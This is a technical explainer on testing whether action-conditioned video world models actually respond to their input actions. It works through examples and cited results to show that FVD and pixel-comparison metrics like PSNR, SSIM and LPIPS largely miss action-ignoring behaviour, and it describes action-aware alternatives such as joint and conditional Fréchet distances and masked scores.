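# Testing Whether a Video World Model Follows Its Actions, and Why Visual-Quality Metrics Cannot Tell

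## What it means for a video world model to follow an action

A video world model is a generative model that predicts what a camera will see next. The action-conditioned kind takes a starting observation, usually one image or a few frames, together with a sequence of actions, and produces a video of what those actions would bring about. One image seldom settles the future (it does not show how heavy a box is), so the model represents a probability distribution over videos:

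p(video | start, action)

A rollout is one video drawn from this distribution. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression but also conditions on a language instruction. It applies the term "world model" only to models that predict how the future changes under the robot's actions, so generating plausible futures is not enough.

"Action" covers several kinds of input. For a robot arm, the action is a series of motor commands. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version of the video generator Cosmos-Predict2.5 that takes a single image and a sequence of robot actions, generates a short run of frames, and starts the next run from the last frame. For a car, the action can be a planned path, given as a list of future positions and headings. Game models such as *ForgeWM* (2026) take key presses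 and mouse movements, and other models take camera movements.

Some models have no recorded actions to learn from, so they use latent actions, which are codes that a network infers from the change between video frames. Genie learned its controls this way from unlabelled internet video (Wang, Deng and colleagues, *From Generation to Simulation*, 2026). As *Action Forcing* (2026) points out, such codes can be hard to interpret and can mean different things in different scenes, which makes it harder to say in advance what a correct rollout should show.

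### What goes wrong when the action has no effect

Researchers often use these models to test a policy, the controller that chooses a robot's actions from its observations. The policy receives the starting image and outputs a few actions, the world model generates the frames that should follow, and the last frame goes back to the policy. At the end, a person or a program judges whether the task succeeded. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), which presents a training method for robot world models, runs this loop and checks how well success rates in the generated videos correlate with success rates on the real robot. If actions had no effect on the video, every policy would face the same distribution of futures from a given start, so a good policy would have the same expected success rate as a useless one.

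Planning fails in much the same way. The planner generates a video for each candidate action, scores the videos and executes the best candidate. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, define a candidate's value as the average usefulness of the videos generated for it. When the videos do not depend on the action, that average is the same for every candidate, and their scores differ only because of sampling noise. This is dangerous in driving. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) observes that a model that cannot show a collision makes a reckless path look as safe as a cautious one.

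The models also generate rollouts that serve as extra training data for a policy. In this use, the harm from not following actions is less certain. A rollout that doesn't match its command trains the policy on a false consequence, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* that synthetic video may still help by varying what the policy sees. A policy's improvement after such training is therefore weak evidence that the world model follows actions.

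### Ignoring, defined

An action-ignoring model is one for which

p(video | start, action) = p(video | start)

for every start and every action. Put in terms of information, the action and the video share none once the start is known: I(action; video | start) = 0, where I is the conditional mutual information, the average amount that learning the action reduces uncertainty about the video.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes action-conditioned models, which receive the action as an input, from action-unconditioned ones, which do not. A model built to take actions as input can still ignore them and behave like an action-unconditioned one. *ActSWM* (2026), a paper on world models for games, notes that conditioning on actions does not ensure that different action sequences produce different rollouts.

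Because the definition concerns distributions, two rollouts from a model that ignores actions can still look quite different if they start from different random noise. The mutual information also depends on which actions the tester tries. If every test clip from a given start uses the same action, the measured information is zero even for a perfect model, because the action never varies.

### Following, and three ways to fall short

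*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to predict different futures for two actions when their true effects differ, and the predicted difference must match the difference in the environment. A difference between rollouts is therefore not enough for action faithfulness. For example, closing a gripper that is already shut should change nothing.

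*Learning What Actions Change* offers a simple way to measure this. Suppose a visible quantity, such as the position of a cup, changes in proportion to the command, with coefficient β in reality and β̂ in the generated video. The error of the response is then (β − β̂)², which is zero only when the model reproduces the true response. In the example below, which uses invented figures, an arm can push a cup 10 cm right or left, and β = 1.

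| Case | Shown after "push right" | Shown after "push left" | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 10 cm right | 10 cm left | 1 |
| Responding too weakly | 4 cm right | 4 cm left | 0.4 |
| Responding wrongly | 10 cm left | 10 cm right | −1 |
| Ignoring | 10 cm right | 10 cm right | 0 |

After "push right" the following model and the ignoring model show exactly the same thing. Only the other command separates them.

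The intermediate cases occur in practice. On Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, *Target-Consistent Action Guidance via Semi-Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Drifting World Models* (2026) found that all the trained models responded too weakly and stopped short of the target. Chen and colleagues found wrong responses in a model they trained on expert demonstrations, which are recorded and usually successful performances of a task. The model replayed the experts' actions accurately. When it was given other actions that the robot could equally well execute, some of its videos broke down visibly, while others showed plausible motion that did not match the command. Other wrong responses are overshooting, which gives a β̂ above 1, and moving the wrong object, which a single coefficient does not capture.

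These labels describe a model's behaviour for particular starts and commands, so several can apply to one model. In a rollout, the arm may follow its command closely while the object it touches does not respond correctly. *Learning What Actions Change* warns that a video can show believable arm motion but be wrong about whether the gripper made contact. This is close to the worst error for a policy test, since contact often decides whether the task succeeds.

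### Why training can produce the fault

Suppose 100 recorded clips all start from the same view of a table with a cup and a bowl. The operator commands the arm to reach for the cup in 95 of them and for the bowl in the other 5. A model that always shows the arm reaching for the cup will be right on 95% of test clips with the same mix of commands. The same model will score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of both commands, and zero on a set with only bowl commands.

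Training on such clips gives the model little reason to use the action. Video generators learn a distribution, so a fairer picture of an action-ignoring model is one that shows the cup reach 95% of the time and the bowl reach 5% of the time, whatever the command. The information it gives up, compared with a model that follows perfectly, is the uncertainty about the command once the scene is known:

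−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits per clip

If the operators had reached for the cup and the bowl equally often, ignoring the action would add 1 bit to the training loss. If they had always reached for the cup, it would add nothing, and no amount of such data could distinguish a model that follows the action from one that ignores it. The training loss also depends on how well the model predicts every surface, shadow and joint in the clip.

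Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, derive the general form. Recorded data come from some behaviour policy π, which picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Averaging over those choices gives the transitions that appear in the data:

T^π(next | s) = ∫ T(next | s, a) π(a | s) da

where T is the true dynamics. When π nearly always picks the same action in a given state, T^π and T almost coincide on the recorded clips. A model can then fit them by learning what the demonstrator usually brings about, and the dependence on the supplied action drops out.

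*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a model by its prediction error when the action is hidden minus its error when the action is available. A model that ignores the action scores zero because hiding the action doesn't change its error. A model that responds to the action wrongly can score below zero. By their theorem, no model can score above I(action; next state | state), which is a property of the environment and the policy that supplied the actions. In the cup example, this limit is 0.29 bits.

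The paper interprets the theorem as a limit on what any model trained on the data can express. But the same policy appears on both sides of the inequality, so the theorem strictly limits only the score a model can earn on commands drawn from that policy. A network trained on narrow data might still generalise to other commands, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Their own experiment, on Push-T in simulation, suggests that it often does not. They trained one model on 3,000 expert episodes, another on 300,000, and a third on the 3,000 plus 500 episodes that an algorithm had collected to reveal what different actions do. They then tested all of them on the actions of a weak policy. One measure was recall for the pusher, roughly the share of its true pixels that the model reproduced:

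| Training data | Recall, pusher | Recall, block |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 | 0.322 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.275 | 0.400 |
| 3,000 expert plus 500 collected | 0.485 | 0.403 |

A hundredfold increase in expert data barely improved the model's score on the pusher, the part of the scene that the action controls directly, while the 500 chosen episodes nearly doubled it. On the block, the extra expert data helped as much as the chosen episodes did. More demonstrations can therefore help, but they are an inefficient way to teach a model the effects of actions that experts don't take.

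Nam and colleagues looked for the same effect inside trained models. They held the state fixed, swapped the action and measured how far the model's internal prediction moved. Across four simulated environments, the prediction moved less where the experts' behaviour was most constrained, such as where an agent heads for a narrow passage between two rooms. They note that low sensitivity does not by itself make a prediction wrong. The pattern is consistent with the cup example, but it does not prove that predictable demonstrations are the whole cause.

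Other parts of the training recipe probably contribute. Most of these models begin as general video generators, which *Most of the Way There* (2026) notes learn from text and images, not from physical actions aligned in time with the frames. The usual training objective also shows the network part of the recorded future. In the form that *Learning What Actions Change* describes, the network receives that future mixed with random noise, (1 − τ) × video + τ × noise, and learns to recover the clean video. At τ = 0.2 the mixture is still four-fifths recorded future, so the network can recover most of the motion without using the action. At generation time it starts from pure noise, with no recorded future to draw on.

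Driving data also have a bias in outcomes, because logs from public roads almost always end safely. The drivers who record them resolve most conflicts in time. *ReSim* (2025) reports that driving models trained only on expert data produce safe but inaccurate futures when given non-expert actions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* gave two existing models footage from just before real crashes, and they often generated a future without the collision. This second result is about predicting accidents, not responding to a changed command, but a model that omits collisions will also tend to show a safe ending after a dangerous steering input.

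### The usual scores, and the claim against them

Developers mostly report these models' quality with five kinds of score:

- Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how far the feature statistics of a set of generated videos lie from those of a set of real ones; lower is better.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the pixel error between a generated frame and its reference frame on a logarithmic scale; higher is better.
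- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure in the two frames; higher is better.
- Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the two frames through the features of a trained neural network; lower is better.
- Human preference is how often people choose one model's video over another's.

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS normally compare a generated video with a recording of a robot or car carrying out the same action from the same start. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, for instance, makes this comparison for 100 randomly chosen episodes of Bridge, a robot dataset. The commands in such a test are the ones the data collectors happened to give, so the test has the same problem as the 95 cups.

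Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim against these scores in *MiraBench*, a benchmark for robot world models. They write that a model that habitually generates plausible successes and one that follows its commands exactly are "indistinguishable under any visual quality metric". They assert this in a review of earlier benchmarks but do not derive it.

The claim that visual-quality metrics cannot tell whether a model follows its actions is hard to defend if taken literally. An arm in the wrong place changes pixels, and some of that change must affect PSNR when it is measured against the right reference. The results in *Learning What Actions Change* are mixed. On one robot, its training method raised the correlation between generated and real success rates for the DreamDojo model from 0.47 to 0.79, and FVD also improved, from 807 to 622. On a second robot, the correlation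 rose from 0.33 to 0.49, while FVD got slightly worse, from 183 to 188. Neither comparison isolates the effect of following the action, since the extra training may have improved the picture for other reasons.

A weaker but more plausible claim is that the scores do react to a wrong action, but so slightly that a little blur, a shift in lighting or a different random seed can affect them more. This would be nearly as serious in practice. Whether it is true depends on how each score is built.

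## Why Fréchet Video Distance does not register whether actions were followed

Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018) introduced Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* to measure what frame-by-frame scores miss, such as whether the frames form a coherent sequence and whether a model's videos are as varied as real ones. They trained more than 3,000 models on BAIR, a set of videos in which a robot arm pushes objects around a table, and asked people which of two generated videos looked better. Among models with nearly identical PSNR, FVD agreed with the raters 81% of the time. FVD works well for its intended purpose, which did not include checking whether a video followed commands.

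### How the distance is computed

The tester collects a set of recorded clips and a set of generated ones. A pretrained network called I3D converts each clip into a list of numbers, the clip's features. I3D was trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of YouTube clips, to label what people are doing. These action labels, such as playing the saxophone, are unrelated to robot commands. Unterthiner and colleagues use the outputs of I3D's final layer as the features, with one number for each of the 400 labels.

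The tester then works out the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features, once for the real clips (r) and once for the generated clips (g). The distance is

FVD = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The μ term grows when the average features differ. The trace term grows when the features spread out differently or vary together differently.

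If the features of both sets followed Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the formula would give the smallest average squared distance between real and generated clips over all possible ways of pairing them:

min E|X − Y|²

Fréchet Video Distance does not register whether actions were followed because any rollout can be paired with any recording. A rollout generated under "push left" can be paired with a recording of "push right" if the two look alike, since neither formula includes the command.

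Because the means and covariances are estimated from a limited number of clips, even two random samples of the same real videos have an FVD above zero. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of clips for every model. Small differences in FVD also mean little. In a separate experiment with 1,800 comparisons, Unterthiner and colleagues found that raters agreed with FVD at close to chance level when two models were less than 50 points apart. The change from 183 to 188 that *Learning What Actions Change* reported for its second robot is far below that margin, though the margin was measured on models from 2018.

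### Why a better feature network would not help

The blindness to commands does not come from I3D. It affects every score that depends on the video alone.

Suppose a test draws starts and actions with probability p(start, action), and the world produces videos with probability p(video | start, action). Let φ(video) be any number computed from a video. Its average over real videos is

Σ p(start, action) p(video | start, action) φ(video)

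summed over starts, actions and videos. A perfectly faithful model has the same average. Now take an action-ignoring model that has learned how often each future follows each start:

q(video | start) = Σ p(action | start) p(video | start, action)

summed over actions. Its average score is

Σ p(start) q(video | start) φ(video)

Substituting the definition of q turns this into the first expression, because p(start) p(action | start) = p(start, action). The averages are therefore equal for every φ.

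The result applies to FVD because FVD is computed from averages of this kind. μ is the average of the features, and each entry of Σ is the average product of two features minus the product of their means. A model that ignores actions but has the right proportions therefore has the same μ and Σ as one that follows them, and both have a true FVD of zero.

Showing the scoring network the starting frames as well as the video does not change the result, because q also has the right distribution for each set of starting frames. Unterthiner and colleagues found that FVD can detect a video that switches to an unrelated scene if the clip includes the starting frames. This helps expose a model that ignores its starting frames, but a model that ignores only its action still continues from the right scene.

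### A gripper with two commands

A one-dimensional example shows what FVD misses and what it detects. Suppose that one command moves a gripper 10 units right (+10) and another moves it 10 units left (−10), that the test uses both equally often, and that the displacement is the only feature. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

(m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. The real displacements have mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

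A faithful model reproduces these statistics and scores 0. A model that ignores the command and moves the gripper left or right with equal probability also scores 0, as does one that reverses every command. A model that always moves left has mean −10 and standard deviation 0, so it scores 10² + 10² = 200. FVD therefore does increase when a model collapses onto one outcome.

Fréchet Video Distance can also rank a model that ignores actions above one that follows them. Suppose a model always moves the gripper in the commanded direction, but only by 8 units. Its movements have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, which gives a distance of 4. The coin-flipping model scores better, although it is useless for choosing between the two commands.

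In a real test, the coin would not land exactly half left and half right. With 256 rollouts and an even split in the recordings, chance adds about 0.4 (100/256) to the coin-flipping model's expected distance, far less than the 200 for collapse.

The coin-flipping model has a distance of 0 only when the test has equal numbers of right and left commands. If 80% of the commands are right and 20% are left, the real displacements have mean 6 and standard deviation 8. The coin-flipping model still produces mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so its distance rises to 36 + 4 = 40, while the faithful model's stays at 0. If every command is "right", the coin-flipping model's distance is 200.

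A tester can use this by calculating FVD on a different mix of commands from the training data, such as the off-expert actions in Chen and colleagues' simulator test. A rise in FVD is still hard to interpret, because unfamiliar commands may also make the picture worse. The mix also has to change for a given starting scene. If the new clips just come from different scenes where other commands are usual, a model that ignores actions can infer the likely command from the scene and still score well.

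### The 2019 comparison on robot videos

Trained models have shown a similar mismatch. *Action-conditioned Benchmarking of Robotic Video Prediction Models* (Serra Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2019) compared five models on BAIR, a dataset in which a robot arm moves at random. Four of the models received the robot's actions, but the fifth, SVG, did not, so it could not follow the actions.

For each model, a small network was trained to estimate how far the gripper had moved between two consecutive generated frames. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in the gripper's recorded movement that the estimates explain. Perfect estimates score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

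| Model | Receives actions | FVD (lower is better) | R² (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVP-VAE | Yes | 409.8 | 0.84 |
| SV2P | Yes | 691.1 | 0.87 |
| SVG | No | 728.2 | −0.06 |
| SAVP | Yes | 738.3 | 0.60 |
| CDNA | Yes | 943.5 | 0.43 |
| Real video | n/a | 0 | 0.82 |

SVG had a better FVD than SAVP and CDNA, two models that used the actions, even though SVG's videos carried no recoverable information about the actions. Its 10-point lead over SAVP is too small to matter, but it beat CDNA by 215 points. CDNA's frames become blurry as the video goes on, and FVD penalises blur heavily. SAVP-VAE had the best FVD and also the second-highest R² of the five models, so a model can do well on both measures. But a good FVD doesn't establish that a model's videos contain information about the actions.

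The R² figures have a weakness too. SV2P and SAVP-VAE scored higher than real video, which would be odd if R² measured faithfulness. Serra Nunes and colleagues suggest that these models' random variables account for things the camera does not show, and that blurred backgrounds help the reading network focus on the arm. The training procedure probably matters as well, because Serra Nunes and colleagues trained a new reader on each model's own output. The reader could therefore learn any regular trace that the command left there, even a wrong one. If it were trained on the output of the reversing gripper model, it would learn that a movement to the left means the command "right" and score close to 1. Later tests with these readers, known as inverse dynamics models, face the same problem.

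FVD values are hard to compare between studies. Serra Nunes and colleagues left out the starting frames and scored 28 predicted frames. They write that this raises FVD but preserves the models' ranking. Yet Unterthiner and colleagues, using shorter clips and their own training runs, had found SAVP well ahead of SV2P on BAIR, with an FVD of 116.4 against 262.5. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) warns that even image compression settings can change FVD enough to make results from different papers incomparable.

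### Weak sensitivity to motion is a separate fault

Most published criticism of FVD concerns how little it reacts to bad motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) made two sets of distorted clips from real videos. In one set they applied the same warp or blur to every frame of a clip, and in the other they used a new distortion for each frame, which made the clip flicker. FID, the still-image version of FVD, differed by about 1% at most between the sets, so the individual frames were about equally bad. The flicker raised FVD by 3.6% to 35.7%, depending on the dataset.

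They also tested clips with no motion. They generated 16,384 videos, froze each on its first frame and picked out 2,048 that together gave a low FVD. For DIGAN, a video generator trained on time-lapse footage of skies, the chosen frozen clips scored 116, better than the 157 for its ordinary moving videos. This was the extreme case. For most other combinations of generator and dataset, the frozen clips scored worse than the moving ones.

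Ge and colleagues attribute the problem to the features I3D learned. A network can label a clip "playing saxophone" by recognizing the saxophone, without using the musician's movements. When they replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos, the frozen sky clips scored 363 and the moving ones 175.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, look inside the distance to explain the difference. They split it into contributions from separate directions in feature space. The contribution of a direction w is

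FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²]

where x is the feature vector of a real clip and T(x) is its counterpart under the best pairing with the generated set. Contributions from a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. Lee and Kim then picked out ten directions in which a steady distortion moves the features most, and ten for added flicker. They measured how much of the distance between real clips and flickering, motion-blurred clips lay along each group:

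| Features | Share along appearance directions | Share along flicker directions |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 66% | 27% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 18% | 61% |

The two groups overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100%. The pattern was weaker for videos from a real generator, ModelScope. With I3D, appearance accounted for 29% of the distance and flicker for 15%, while with VideoMAE-v2 each accounted for just under 10%.

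This matters for world models because an action shows up mainly as motion. With I3D features, even the faults that FVD can in principle detect, such as an arm that always moves the same way, may change the score less than a loss of sharpness does. VideoMAE-v2 features should help with those faults. The survey *Video Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a variant from the same year, Fréchet Video Motion Distance, which compares statistics of the movement in the two sets and might also help. Neither change helps with the coin-flipping model, because its gripper moves smoothly and realistically in every video and the proof above holds for motion features too.

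### Distances that include the action

The direct remedy is to put the action into the comparison. DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, did this for image generators that take an instruction, such as a class label or the outline of an object. Their Fréchet Joint Distance (FJD) joins the features of each image to a numerical code for its condition:

z = (f(image), α h(condition))

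It then applies the usual Fréchet formula to z. The weight α sets how much the condition counts, and at α = 0 the result is ordinary FID. The recommended α is the average length of the image features divided by the average length of the condition codes. The same construction works for video, with f(video) and the action in place of the image and its condition.

In the gripper example, coding the two commands as +10 and −10 makes α equal to 1. Real displacements then always equal the commands, so their covariance is 100. The covariance is 0 for the coin-flipping model and −100 for the reversing model. Unlike Fréchet Video Distance, the joint distance includes these covariances.

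A related measure is the conditional Fréchet distance of Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance*. It compares the real and generated distributions separately for each condition and averages the results. In Gaussian form it is

|μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr[(C_r − C_g) C_a⁻¹ (C_r − C_g)ᵀ] + S

Here C_r and C_g are the covariances of the action codes with the real and generated features, respectively, C_a is the covariance of the action codes, and S compares the spread left in the real and generated features once the action is known. For the coin-flipping model, the first term is 0, the second is 100²/100 = 100, and S is 100.

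| Gripper model | Ordinary distance | Joint distance | Conditional distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right direction, only 8 units | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin-flipping | 0 | about 117 | 200 |
| Reversing | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Always left | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Both new distances ranked the weakly responding model above the coin-flipping one. Soloveitchik and colleagues prove that, when the real and generated sets use the same distribution of conditions, the joint distance lies between the ordinary and conditional distances and approaches the conditional one as α grows. They also prove that the ordinary distance never exceeds the conditional one. A model with a conditional distance of zero therefore has an ordinary distance of zero, but a model with an ordinary distance of zero can still have a positive conditional distance, because it can "completely ignore the conditioning and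 just shuffle the outputs".

### Evidence from image generators

DeVries and colleagues tested their measure, FJD, on 10,000 synthetic pictures of simple shapes. They used a copy of the set as the generator's output and swapped the conditions of 30% of the copies between pictures that differed in a single attribute, such as horizontal position. The pictures did not change, so FID stayed constant however far apart the swapped positions were. FJD rose with the offset when the condition was a bounding box or an object mask. When the condition was only the class of the shape, FJD also stayed constant, because a class label contains no position. Similarly, if a joint distance for robot video used only the instruction "pick up the cup" as its condition, it could not detect that the arm took a different path from the one commanded.

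They also trained small generators of handwritten digits, varying how strongly training rewarded showing the requested digit. The table shows the models that scored best on FID, on FJD and on accuracy, which is how often a separate classifier recognised the requested digit.

| Weight on the requested digit | FID | FJD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56.87 | 79.65 | 12.22% |
| 1.0 | 62.39 | 65.31 | 74.90% |
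| 5.0 | 115.23 | 119.10 | 98.01% |

Choosing by FID would have selected a model that produced the requested digit about as often as guessing among ten digits would, which is 10% of the time. But the model that followed requests best had the worst FJD, because its pictures were poorer. FJD depends on both picture quality and how well a model follows requests, so a tester cannot use it to measure the second alone. Subtracting FID from FJD can fail to separate the two. DeVries and colleagues did find smaller gaps for more accurate models on ImageNet, a large photo collection, but in the gripper example the model that always moves left, whatever the action, has a gap of zero.

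Soloveitchik and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a task that required a model to rotate pictures of faces. MUNIT, trained on unmatched inputs and outputs, had an FID of 37.0, while pix2pix, trained on matched pairs, had 41.2 (lower is better). MUNIT's faces looked slightly better but had no connection to the input pictures. On the conditional distance, where lower is also better, pix2pix scored 62.4 and MUNIT 91.8.

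Both groups also report evidence against needing a new measure. When Soloveitchik and colleagues compared many generators, all trained on matched pairs, FID and the conditional distance usually behaved alike. DeVries and colleagues found that FID and FJD mostly ranked published models in the same order. An ordinary distance such as FID may be enough when every candidate already follows its input. Action-conditioned video models also train on matched pairs, of commands and recordings, but expert demonstrations train them much less strongly to use the command.

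### Limits of the joint and conditional distances

Expert data make these distances less sensitive too. Suppose 95% of the gripper commands are "right" and 5% are "left", like the cups and bowls earlier, and a model that ignores actions reproduces those proportions. Its joint distance falls from 117 to about 22, and it is zero if the test contains only one command. A joint distance on expert recordings therefore has little power to detect that a model ignores actions, and the test still needs varied commands.

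The distance is also limited because it compares only means and covariances. Suppose half the recordings come from a camera in front of the robot and half from one behind it. The same command then moves the gripper right in the picture in half the clips and left in the other half. The covariance between command and displacement is therefore zero even in the real videos, so the faithful, coin-flipping and reversing models all score 0 again. Adding camera position as a feature would not fix this, because the direction of displacement depends on camera and command together, and covariances only relate features in pairs.

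The conditional measures also need more data. Soloveitchik and colleagues found that both their conditional distance and a joint distance required more samples than FID. They considered a test set of 300 images too small and enlarged it to 10,000. Robot tests often use far fewer clips. The Cosmos-Predict2.5 evaluation, for example, used 100 Bridge episodes.

For a game with a few keys, a tester could calculate FVD separately for each key and average the results. In *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020) develop a similar measure for image classes, with one part for differences within each class and another for differences between the class averages. They argue that FID plus a classifier's accuracy cannot fully replace this measure. In their example, the features of two classes form two rings around the same centre, with radii 1 and 3 in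 one dataset and 1.5 and 2.5 in the other. A classifier separates the rings perfectly in both datasets, and they give the FID between the datasets as zero. The true distance is about 0.03, because they average standard deviations where the calculation needs variances. Their argument still holds, since changing the outer radius from 2.5 to about 2.78 would make the distance zero. In a world model, the equivalent fault would be a gentle push that moves the cup too far and a hard push that does not move it far enough, with the two still easy to tell apart.

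Developers of action-conditioned video models do not seem to have adopted joint or conditional Fréchet distances. *Action Images* (2026), which draws robot actions as images, still scores its action-conditioned videos with PSNR, SSIM, FVD and LPIPS. Bateman and colleagues call matching the dataset's overall distribution of videos a misaligned goal for robotics, where a rollout is useful only if it reproduces the changes that the action causes. Some developers keep the usual scores and add a separate check. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), for example, introduces an Action Recoverability Ratio, based on predicting the action from the generated motion. *WorldGym* (2025), a system for testing robot policies inside a world model, rejects FVD for this purpose because FVD does not capture how a video responds to fine-grained actions. WorldGym instead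 measures the squared error between each rollout and the recording of the same commands, reasoning that little uncertainty about the video should remain once the commands are known.

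## How little pixel comparisons react to a wrong action

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare each rollout with its own reference video, which records the same action from the same start. Unlike FVD, they can therefore in principle detect a wrong action. The coin-flipping gripper goes the wrong way in half its rollouts, and in each of those the pixels around the gripper differ from the reference. This worsens the scores, but often by less than an ordinary difference in picture quality would.

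### What a misplaced gripper costs in PSNR

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (generated − reference)² over all the pixels in a frame. Then

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(P² / MSE)

where P is the largest value a pixel can take. With pixel values from 0 to 1, P is 1 and the formula becomes −10 log₁₀(MSE). Halving the error adds about 3 decibels (dB).

Suppose a model's general rendering error, from slightly wrong textures and lighting, is 0.004. Its PSNR is 23.98 dB. Now suppose the model also puts the gripper in the wrong place. This adds a squared error of 0.04, a brightness difference of 0.2, on 1% of the pixels, counting both where the gripper appears and where it should have been. The MSE rises to

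0.004 + 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0044

and PSNR falls to 23.57 dB, a loss of 0.41 dB. A second model puts the gripper in the right place but has a rendering error of 0.005. It gets only 23.01 dB, so it ranks below the model that got the action wrong.

The loss from a wrong action is, in general,

10 log₁₀(1 + f e / r)

where f is the fraction of pixels affected, e the squared error added there and r the rendering error everywhere. The loss is not always small. A white gripper on a black table has e = 1, and misplacing it would cost 5.4 dB. If the rendering error were 0.0004 instead of 0.004, the original mistake would cost 3 dB. PSNR therefore reacts more to actions when the models under test already render accurately.

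This may help explain a result in *R²-WAM* (2026), which used PSNR as feedback for further training of a robot video model. On 500 simulated episodes, the share of rollouts that failed to follow the action fell from 32.0% to 18.6%. PSNR after this training was 31.94 dB, equivalent to an MSE of about 0.0006. At that level, the misplaced gripper would lower PSNR by about 2 dB. Feedback based directly on whether the robot's motion matched the action corrected further errors and gave the highest PSNR and SSIM in the comparison.

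Averaging over time weakens the signal further. If the gripper is wrong in only 4 of 16 frames, the average loss in the first example drops from 0.41 to about 0.1 dB. Some tests also include a frame the model could hardly get wrong. *WorldLine* (2026), for instance, includes the starting frame in its PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS averages.

SSIM and LPIPS measure the difference differently, but they also normally average it over the frame. SSIM compares small windows. If the windows that touch the gripper make up 2% of the frame and their similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the SSIM of the whole frame falls by 0.01.

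### Why a blurred guess scores well

Squared error also favors a blurred average over a sharp guess. Suppose the gripper moves left in half the recordings and right in the other half, and take a pixel on the left that is 1 when the gripper covers it and 0 otherwise. A model that ignores the command and draws a sharp gripper on a random side has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. A model that draws a half-transparent gripper on both sides gives the pixel a value of 0.5, so its error is always 0.25, half as large, even though its picture shows something that never happens.

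The same holds for any pixel. If its value varies from recording to recording with variance V, and the model has no information about which value will occur, the expected squared errors are

sharp random guess: 2V
average of the possible values: V

A faithful model can lose in the same way when the outcome is uncertain. If a push is equally likely to tip a box left or right, a model that shows one sharp outcome will score worse on average than one that blurs the two together. The squared error that WorldGym uses avoids this problem only to the extent that the start and the commands determine the outcome.

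For this reason, *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Action Recoverability Ratio, uses PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS only to judge its codec, not its rollouts. The codec compresses and restores frames, so the right answer is known. Even there, the scores disagreed. Of the four versions tested, the one trained without the two perceptual losses, which penalise differences in the features of trained networks, had the best PSNR (30.3 dB, against 29.7 for the standard version) and the best SSIM. But it also had the worst LPIPS (0.104 against 0.051) and the worst FID (25.0 against 5.4).

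LPIPS thus detects blur better than PSNR does. It still reacts little to a sharp gripper in the wrong place, because the gripper is small and most of the frame is unchanged.

### Scoring only the part that moves

*RoboAlign-R1* (2026) notes that the static background, which is easy to reproduce, dominates PSNR and SSIM in robot videos. It therefore also calculates both scores inside a mask that covers only the moving region. In RT-1, a robot dataset, this region typically fills 30–35% of the frame. The table gives the PSNR in dB for the gripper example with masks of two sizes.

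| Region scored | Right place, rendering error 0.004 | Wrong place, rendering error 0.004 | Right place, rendering error 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 23.98 | 23.57 | 23.01 |
| 30% of the frame | 23.98 | 22.73 | 23.01 |
| Only the affected 1% | 23.98 | 13.57 | 23.01 |

The 30% mask puts the faithful model ahead, but only by 0.28 dB. With a tight mask the gap is more than 9 dB.

These figures assume that the mask covers every wrong pixel, which a mask drawn from the reference video alone may not do. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) uses a softer version of masking that weights each pixel's squared error by

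w = 0.01 + m

where m is the most that the pixel departs from its first-frame value in the reference video. A pixel that changes by 0.5 has a weight of 0.51, while one that never changes has 0.01. If the robot should push a cup and the model also moves a bowl that should have stayed still, errors on the bowl's pixels count about one-fiftieth as much as errors on the cup's. A tester can avoid this by including everything that moves in either video.

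Masking is simple for PSNR, which treats each pixel separately, but less so for SSIM and LPIPS. An SSIM window can straddle the edge of the mask, and each LPIPS feature depends on a wide patch of the image. To score everything except the robot, *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) shrank the scored region by five pixels for SSIM. For LPIPS, it pasted the robot's pixels from the reference into the generated frame, but it acknowledges that the result is still not strictly confined to the region. *RoboAlign-R1* instead blacked out the background in both frames. Masked scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

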